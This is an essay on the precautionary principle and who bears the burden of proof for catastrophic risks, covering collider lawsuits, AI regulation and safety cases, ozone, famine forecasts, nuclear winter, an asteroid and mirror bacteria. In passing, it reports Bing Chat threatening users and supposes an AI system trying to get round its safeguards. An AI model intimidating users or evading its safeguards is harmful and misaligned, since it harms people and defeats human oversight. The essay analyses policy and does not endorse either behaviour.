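Mirror bacteria show how this could work. One version of the precautionary principle calls for precautions against any catastrophe that science makes plausible. The biologists who wanted to halt the research described a plausible way for mirror bacteria to cause mass death. A halt might mean losing some useful medicines, but nobody has described a comparable way for it to cause a catastrophe. The principle therefore supports the halt without also forbidding it. If stricter laboratory rules would give the same protection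 with fewer drawbacks, it would be more efficient to adopt those instead.

AI is a harder case because someone might argue that a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead, or would delay defences against engineered viruses. If these dangers are also plausible, the same version of the principle forbids both pausing and continuing. Steel would then demand stronger evidence of a threat, until the principle forbids only one of the two options. This answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but people still have to compare the evidence on each side, which is what they already disagreed about.

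### The collider lawsuits

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked courts in several countries to stop it. *The Black Hole Case*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson, describes how these suits failed without a ruling on whether the collider was dangerous. In Switzerland, CERN had immunity under a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights sent a brief email refusing to intervene and gave no reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor found that the American government's part in the project was too small for the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on to apply. She added that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that politics was the proper place for it.

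German courts considered the science more directly. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, an appeal court in Münster relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 to conclude that the collider could not be a hazard. But CERN had since stopped relying on the 2003 report's argument that any black holes would evaporate.

The woman who lost in Münster took her case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. She feared that the Earth might have less than five years left, and wanted the German government to press CERN to limit the collider to energies that older machines had already reached until experiments had disproved the warnings. The court's decision, BVerfG (2010), explains unusually clearly who must prove what. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state has to act, and harm on an apocalyptic scale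 must be "practically excluded". If experts seriously discuss such a danger, or cannot fully rule it out, the state must take precautions, or withdraw if it is helping to create the risk.

But a complainant must first explain coherently how the danger would arise. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the woman lost because she could not do this for the disaster she feared from the collider. The judges thought isolated warnings were not enough, because officials could not otherwise tell relevant warnings from baseless prophecies. On the evidence before them, even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority thought these models had been refuted.

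Under this arrangement, the critic has to meet only a low standard before the burden shifts to the state, which has to meet a very high one. This is sensible, but its weak point is who decides whether the state has met its burden. The court left the scientific assessment to the government and checked only whether officials had done it responsibly. Germany was one of the 20 countries that ran CERN, so the government was judging a risk it had helped to create.

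American judges can also act before anyone is hurt. In a 1946 case that Johnson discusses, a railway company feared landslides and wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. Equal numbers of experts supported each side. The trial judge refused, because a landslide would kill people only if it happened just as a train was passing. The appeal court overruled him, declaring that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In 1982, however, patients at a psychiatric hospital tried and failed to stop a homeless shelter from opening next door. The judge agreed that courts can prevent a danger to life before it causes injury, but the patients lost because they hadn't met their burden of proving that there was one.

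### Johnson's proposal

Some American courts will halt an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. The end of the world is worse than any delay to an experiment, so a collider case would depend entirely on whether the questions were serious. A judge can't check the physics. Asking whether most physicists accept the safety argument doesn't help much either, because the complaint is that physicists have misjudged their own experiment.

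Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the problem for a judge. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, assumed that an earlier collider in New York had a 1 in a million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and valued the loss at $500 trillion. He calculated that the experiment would cost $100 million more than it was worth. Johnson raised the assumed benefits from $250 million to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned the net loss into a gain of $1.1 billion. Both sets of figures are largely guesses, so whichever side had to prove its case with them would lose.

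Johnson therefore wants judges to examine the scientists and their reasoning instead. They should ask how new and unsettled the theory is, how easily the work could contain a mistake, whether the group's culture discourages doubt, and who gains from the conclusion. The collider's safety case looks less secure on these tests. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make black holes. Two years later, other physicists showed that the LHC might. CERN then relied on the argument that any such black holes would evaporate, until a leading theorist questioned it in 2004.

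Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also suggests comparing experts' assurances with what they say when their own work is not at stake. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall considers the risk from the LHC negligible, but when she writes about the financial crisis, she warns that experts ignored unlikely events and had conflicts of interest. Johnson also quotes John Ellis, a CERN physicist who worked on the safety review, as calling such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

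A judge can answer these questions, but the answers are weak evidence of danger. Ellis made his remark because he thought the cosmic-ray argument answered each new worry. Someone with an excellent safety case might say the same thing as someone who had never taken the danger seriously. Randall could reasonably trust an argument from the survival of old stars more than a bank's model of mortgages. Physicists who replace a doubtful argument with a better one make their conclusion more reliable, even if it hasn't changed.

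Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the LHC. He sees that if judges halted every experiment they couldn't understand, any objector could block complicated research, but that refusing to hear such cases would leave scientists to rule on their own safety. His tests are better suited to deciding whether critics have met the burden of production. If a safety case is new, complicated and written by people with a stake in it, a judge has good reason to order an independent review, even if she has no grounds for stopping the experiment.

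### Proof of danger or proof of safety?

The dispute over AI is the current test of these rules. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen demanded extraordinary proof from people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. He asked what testable hypothesis they had and what would show it to be false, and complained that they usually answered that nobody can prove the catastrophe won't happen.

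He is right that this answer is inadequate. If it were enough, people could use it to block any technology, and no developer could refute it. Restrictions also do harm if they delay useful medicines or protect large companies from competitors. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, makes a more moderate demand. He would keep the existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

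Conclusive proof of an unprecedented catastrophe may arrive only with the catastrophe. Andreessen's title is also a standpoint in van Eemeren and Grootendorst's sense, and a very optimistic one, so he bears a burden of proof too.

Other people want developers to prove that their systems are safe. In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they are imposing a risk on everyone, including people who will never use their products, and that nobody could undo the worst outcome. If a company can't explain why its system is safe, other people have little reason to accept the risk.

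Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe becomes unreasonable if the standard is too high. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the reasoning of computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, which nobody has achieved. If developers must guarantee safety forever, the burden of proof amounts to a permanent ban. Yampolskiy might welcome that, but he would then need to defend the ban itself.

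The same study compares him with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects developers to improve AI gradually and to find countermeasures as problems appear. They agree about what AI can do now, and both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. More evidence about today's systems could therefore fail to change either man's mind.

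### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance so quickly that they are unprepared or too late to reduce the risk.

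One response is to require more evidence for some measures than for others. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. This argument is strongest for expensive rules that would be hard to reverse, because a government that guesses wrong could burden thousands of developers and still miss the real danger.

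*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that a high standard of proof can prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to meet it. AI companies hold much of that evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If outsiders must prove harm, companies therefore benefit from not looking for it.

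The three researchers distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced systems, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

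This is the most useful answer to the dilemma, because it gives developers the burden of production without requiring them to prove safety. It also fits the earlier point that people can justify investigating a danger at a lower probability than they would need to justify paying for protection against it. But process rules can be onerous too. Registering a system takes some paperwork, whereas an outside assessment could delay its release for months. Casper and colleagues also want courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could make the developer liable for falling short. They reply that the largest companies have already promised many of these measures, and that if the information later leads to stricter rules, it will be because policymakers found it persuasive.

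Their comparison with the tobacco industry is less convincing. They print recent quotations about AI beside statements opposing action on smoking in 1965 and on climate change in 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but people resisting a false alarm would also ask for more evidence. They also report that the 2024 article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

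The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted evaluations, incident reports and monitoring, though they gave regulators no particular role in them. In a later version, published in *Science* in 2025, they argued that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. The groups still disagree mainly about how far governments should compel companies to produce that evidence.

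### What developers have to show

Governments have mostly asked developers for documents. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues compared the rules in Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States with 15 goals of their own. The European Union fully met nine, including those on internal risk assessments and incident reports. The United Kingdom and the United States each fully met only one, by having a government institute that studied AI safety. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, though China, the European Union and South Korea partly required them.

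California's SB 1047 is an example of how lawmakers have divided the burden of proof. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing an advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling for an evidence-based approach.

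A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now publish their methods for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise their assessments when they release a new advanced model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They bear a burden of production but not of persuasion, because they do not have to convince an official that a model is safe before releasing it.

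An audit can add an independent check, but its value depends on what the auditor examines. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan, and the plan overlooks a danger, the company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous system.

A safety case comes closer to a burden of persuasion. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator, which can reject them. An AI developer might argue that its system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would contain it even if it tried. The developer would have to support the first argument with tests of the system's abilities, and could no longer use it once the system became capable enough. For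 the second, it would need evidence that the safeguards would work against a system trying to get round them.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they already assumed the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for 30 years. A regulator that can reject a safety case guards against this only if it has the expertise to find the flaws, and for advanced AI much of that expertise is in the companies themselves.

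## How were past claims of catastrophe assessed?

Rules about evidence, deference and proof are easier to judge when people know how a warning turned out, or at least how experts treated it. This section compares five warnings from the past sixty years, about damage to the ozone layer, mass famine, nuclear winter, the asteroid 2024 YR4 and mirror bacteria. For each, it covers who made the claim, what other experts thought, which evidence mattered most, who had to prove what, and what happened. Not all five concerned the end of civilisation. The asteroid could at worst have destroyed a city, but astronomers use the same methods for asteroids large enough to kill billions.

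### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift upwards unchanged until, 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

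Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reactions, so it can destroy many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years. If production continued at the same rate, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their 1970s level.

The claim that spray cans could harm the ozone layer was not very improbable given what chemists already knew, though it sounded absurd. They could study the reactions in a laboratory, and the amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched the total that industry had ever made, so the gases were clearly accumulating. Specialists took the idea seriously at once. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland recalls sending an early copy of the paper to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, who invited him to lecture on it in Stockholm before it was in print.

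The industry had a lot to lose. By 1968 companies were selling 2.3 billion CFC spray cans a year, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This put the burden of proof on the critics, and waiting for proof was risky. CFCs take years to reach the ozone layer, so Molina and Rowland had warned that any damage would keep growing for some time after people first detected it. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC spray cans based on the theory, but producers kept selling CFCs for other uses.

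Official estimates then became less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued emissions to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered this to between 2% and 4%. A year later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. The 1974 paper covered only reactions between gases, and noted that almost nothing was known about reactions on solid particles. Scientists later found that reactions on the surfaces of polar ice clouds had made the loss so severe. The original argument was incomplete and had understated the danger.

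Governments agreed in September 1987 to control CFC emissions (*This Week's Citation Classic*, 1987). They signed this agreement, the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had finished establishing what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and later strengthened it into a ban. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, Rowland (1996) reported that some CFCs had already reached their peak concentration, but he expected large Antarctic ozone losses every spring until the middle of the 21st century.

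### The famines that Ehrlich predicted

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The 1971 edition extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s", but still predicted at least 10 million deaths from starvation in each year of the 1970s.

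A population growing by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. Ehrlich began by calculating that if humanity kept doubling at that rate for about 900 years, there would be roughly 100 people for every square yard of the Earth's surface. He knew this was absurd, and used it to show that growth has to stop at some point. The calculation does show that, but it doesn't show that growth will stop soon or that famine will stop it.

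For the more urgent claim, Ehrlich relied on conditions in poor countries, where populations were doubling every 20 to 35 years. Food supplies would have to double just as fast to stop people becoming worse fed, and he thought even the United States would find that extremely difficult. He mocked people who saw hope in falling birth rates, comparing them to someone who thinks spring is coming because 22 December is two degrees warmer than the day before. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* points out that he assumed current behaviour would not change. But farmers in Asia and Latin America adopted new wheat and rice varieties that produced far more grain, and parents began having fewer children.

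There was already evidence against Ehrlich. India, which he considered a hopeless case, had a record wheat harvest in 1968. The world's death rate kept falling in the 1970s. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a hostile article published after his death, puts famine deaths in the entire 2010s at 1.1 million, about a ninth of what he had predicted for a single year.

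Ehrlich was a biologist at Stanford University, known among his peers for research on butterflies and the plants they evolved with, according to *The book that incited a worldwide fear of overpopulation* (2018). He understood how populations grow, but whether people would starve also depended on plant breeding, trade and economics, where he had no special expertise. The agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul had published a similar warning, *Famine 1975!*, the year before Ehrlich's book, but Ehrlich was much more famous. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that his book sold more than 2 million copies and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times. This popularity shows that he was persuasive, which is weak evidence that he was right.

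No independent body examined the forecast and set out what would count for or against it. Ehrlich nevertheless wanted drastic action, including compulsory population control if voluntary methods failed. In the mid-1970s India's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under pressure. Fear of overpopulation was widespread and predated Ehrlich's book, so he does not bear all the blame, but the episode shows how much harm a government can do when it acts on such a fear.

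### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published *Nuclear winter* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that smoke and dust from a war involving several thousand megatons of explosives could encircle the Earth within two weeks, reduce average sunlight to a few per cent of normal, and cool the land to below freezing.

That winter, Sagan (1983) set a standard for his own claim when he wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. Unlike his better-known maxim, this standard depends on the stakes. It need not conflict with Price's "Big bang, low bar", because announcing that a catastrophe would happen takes stronger evidence than investigating whether it might.

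Sagan thought his evidence met the standard. Almost 100 scientists had discussed the work at a meeting in April 1983, and other researchers had made half a dozen calculations that supported it. He admitted that nobody could check the result by experiment, "at least not more than once". He also drew the firm conclusion that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time.

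Critics attacked both the science and the publicity campaign. The scientists had announced their findings at a public conference about seven weeks before the journal article appeared (Reason, *Nuclear Winter*, 1985). *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) opened with Sagan's own sentence about standards of evidence and argued that the theory had collapsed. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (vvattsupwiththat, 2016), a critic's blog post, quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. Sagan had thanked Rathjens for discussing or reviewing an earlier version of his article. The publicity may be a reason to suspect the scientists of overconfidence, but it doesn't affect how much smoke a burning city produces.

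The same five authors, Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, revised their numbers in 1990.

| Quantity | 1983 estimate | 1990 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooling of the land | 10–25°C | 10–20°C in midsummer at northern mid-latitudes |
| Soot as a share of the fuel burned in cities | About 0.5% | Five to six times higher |
| Share that rain removes from the smoke at once | 25–50% | 10–25% |

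They also reduced their estimates of some fuels, such as construction timber, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But they estimated that the fuel would produce more soot, so the predicted cooling changed little. A sceptic could reasonably distrust these corrections, since they cancelled out so neatly and the scientists were revising their own work. Panels convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, the International Council of Scientific Unions and the United Nations, however, had also examined the question. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that the large studies of the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but supported the general conclusion.

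Ross finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly supported the theory of nuclear winter, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. He stresses that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that nuclear winter would undermine. But Sagan wanted disarmament, so both sides had a motive, and a layperson gains little by comparing motives. It is more useful to look at their disagreement over how much soot would reach the stratosphere, the dry upper layer where particles can stay for years. Lower down, weather removes soot within days or weeks.

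Real fires only partly test predictions about smoke from nuclear war, because none has been a modern city burning after a nuclear attack. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan feared that the smoke would disrupt harvests in South Asia, but it stayed too low to do so. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) cites evidence that other intense fires can carry material to the bottom of the stratosphere.

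The US Congress had asked the National Academies to review the whole subject. Their committee found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about which weapons countries would use, how cities would burn, and how societies would respond. It also thought that many older studies had assumed wars far larger than today's stockpiles allow. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, whereas Sagan counted nearly 50,000 in the American and Soviet arsenals in 1983. The committee did no modelling and gave no estimate of the damage, but recommended that research teams run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

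More than forty years after the first warning, nobody had organised such a comparison on the scale needed. A review by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) found that government interest in nuclear winter had remained low. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. There has been no nuclear war to test the theory, and neither side has ever clearly had the burden of proof.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

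Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 50 metres wide, in December 2024 and soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories, issues a notice when the chance of an impact reaches 1%. This rule predated the asteroid's discovery, so nobody had to argue about whether to announce the danger.

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact |
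|---|---|
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (European Space Agency) |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.27% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The peak impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'*. The estimate began to fall when observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved it within a day, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports. The final notice from IAWN (2025) ruled out any significant chance of an impact for the next century.

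The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can rise sharply before it falls to zero, even if nobody has made a mistake. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question. Suppose this line is 1 million kilometres long and the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on it. If every place on the line is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, because the Earth now takes up more of the line. When the line shrinks to 100,000 kilometres, the chance is about 13% if the Earth is still on it and zero if it isn't.

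An estimated impact probability that starts at 1% and changes gradually has about a 1 in 3 chance of reaching 3% at some point, although only 1 in 100 such asteroids will hit. A tripling is therefore no reason to expect the estimate to keep rising. The asteroid will miss, but that does not make the 3.1% estimate wrong. If astronomers' estimates are reliable, about 31 in 32 asteroids given that estimate should miss.

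Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how dangerous an object is. The scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. Level 0 means the chance is effectively zero or the object is too small to matter, level 1 is for routine discoveries that pose no unusual danger, and level 10 is for a certain collision that could threaten civilisation. 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which is for objects that have at least a 1% chance of causing local destruction and deserve astronomers' attention.

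Richard Binzel, who devised the scale, explains in Smithsonian magazine's *The riskiest asteroid ever is no longer a threat* that objects less than about 100 metres wide drop to level 0 once their chance of impact is below 1 in 1,000. The chance must be even lower for larger objects. The scale therefore includes a version of Price's principle, with exact numbers agreed in advance.

### Mirror life

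Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might struggle to recognise a mirror-image bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They thought that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one.

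*Mirror Life*, written by two of the signatories for Think Global Health, reports that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that some had spent years working towards the technology they now opposed. That makes the warning stronger evidence, though 38 volunteers can't be taken to represent biologists in general. The signatories estimated that mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away.

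The group published a long technical report with the warning so that other scientists could check its reasoning. Supporters also arranged conferences to scrutinise the findings, including one at the National University of Singapore, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. Since then, the debate has been more about where research should stop than whether anyone should build a mirror bacterium. Some chemists who make mirror-image molecules worry that broad limits would obstruct useful work. The body breaks down these molecules slowly, so they could be used as long-lasting drugs, and unlike bacteria, they cannot reproduce. Critics can also point out that restrictions would affect laboratories now, while the danger is decades away and may never come.

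These objections affect which precautions are justified, but neither shows that mirror bacteria would be harmless. Little would be lost by banning the creation of a complete organism, because nobody can make one yet. A ban on mirror-image enzymes would sacrifice much more, and would need a stronger argument that these enzymes are a step towards the organism.

Testing the main claim directly would mean creating the mirror bacteria that people fear, but scientists can safely test parts of the argument. For example, they can expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins or check which nutrients a mirror bacterium could use. If ordinary immune defences recognised mirror-image molecules well, the case for alarm would be much weaker.

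### Why some disputes ended sooner

| Case | What people could measure early | Shared model | Threshold agreed in advance | Independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | CFCs in the air, and later ozone itself | Yes, but incomplete | No | Yes |
| Famine | Harvests and birth rates | No | No | No |
| Nuclear winter | Smoke from other large fires | For the climate, but not for burning cities | No | Yes |
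| 2024 YR4 | The asteroid's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror life | Reactions of immune cells to mirror-image molecules | Not yet | No | Only beginning |

Early measurements seem to matter most. Astronomers settled the question of 2024 YR4 in about two months because they tested the forecast against each night's observations. The dispute over ozone lasted more than a decade, and the discovery that changed it came from instruments that had recorded ozone above Antarctica since the 1950s. Independent panels have reviewed nuclear winter repeatedly, but they could not settle it without better data on fires. People also have to be willing to use the measurements. Ehrlich had data on harvests and birth rates but dismissed the early signs that both were changing.

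An agreed threshold prevents people from changing the standard of evidence once they know whom a warning will hurt. DuPont's promise to act on "reputable evidence" did not specify how much ozone had to disappear or who would judge the evidence. But a threshold such as 1% is useful only when different experts would calculate roughly the same probability. NASA's and the European Space Agency's estimates differed by only 0.3 percentage points at the peak. For nuclear winter, experts can't agree on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, so with a threshold they would just argue about whether the risk exceeded it.

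These five cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings prove right. They are well known, and the outcomes of three were clear before anyone chose them for comparison. A different selection could have included the fears that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere or that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, or any number of failed prophecies. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to list every serious scientific warning from a particular year, without looking at the outcomes, and decide what would count as success. Including forgotten false alarms would probably lower the rate. The list would still omit dangers that nobody noticed.

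### When the disaster doesn't happen

Even a complete list of past warnings would be hard to score, because a warning that people act on can look false afterwards. Molina and Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and without limits on CFCs the damage would have shown that they were right. Because governments imposed limits, someone who remembers the headlines of the 1980s may conclude that scientists exaggerated.

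The absence of a disaster after effective precautions is almost no evidence about whether the precautions were necessary. Suppose a listener gives a warning a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the disaster has an 80% chance of happening without precautions and an 8% chance with them. If it is wrong, there will be no disaster either way. When no disaster happens, her estimate that the warning was right should fall to about 17% if nobody took precautions, but only to about 48% if people did.

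She therefore has to look at the evidence for each step that would have led to the disaster. For ozone, that evidence is strong. Scientists had detected CFCs in the air and confirmed the chemistry, and the Antarctic hole opened before the restrictions began. CFC concentrations stopped rising once production fell. In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. The simulation depends on its assumptions about growth, but measurements support the chemistry it uses.

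People who were wrong can use the same excuse. According to a summary on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, Ehrlich later admitted underestimating the new crops, but he also gave some of the credit for avoiding famine to the fall in birth rates that his book had called for. Lower birth rates did help over the long run, but they don't excuse his forecast. He had said that hundreds of millions would starve whatever anyone did, and the world's population still grew from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to more than 5 billion in 1990. The main reason the famines didn't happen is that farmers grew more food, which he had said would at best delay them.

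Ehrlich gave dates, so his forecast can be judged against them even if a defender calls it "premature", the word that Genetic Literacy Project quotes from the *New York Times* obituary. The 1971 edition said that the next nine years would probably tell the story. A forecast of famine with no date could never fail, because its defenders could always say that the famine was still to come.

Mirror life could leave people with the same uncertainty. If every laboratory agrees not to build a mirror bacterium, no outbreak will occur, whether or not the 38 scientists were right. Tests on mirror-image molecules would then be the only way to find out whether the halt prevented a catastrophe or only delayed useful research.
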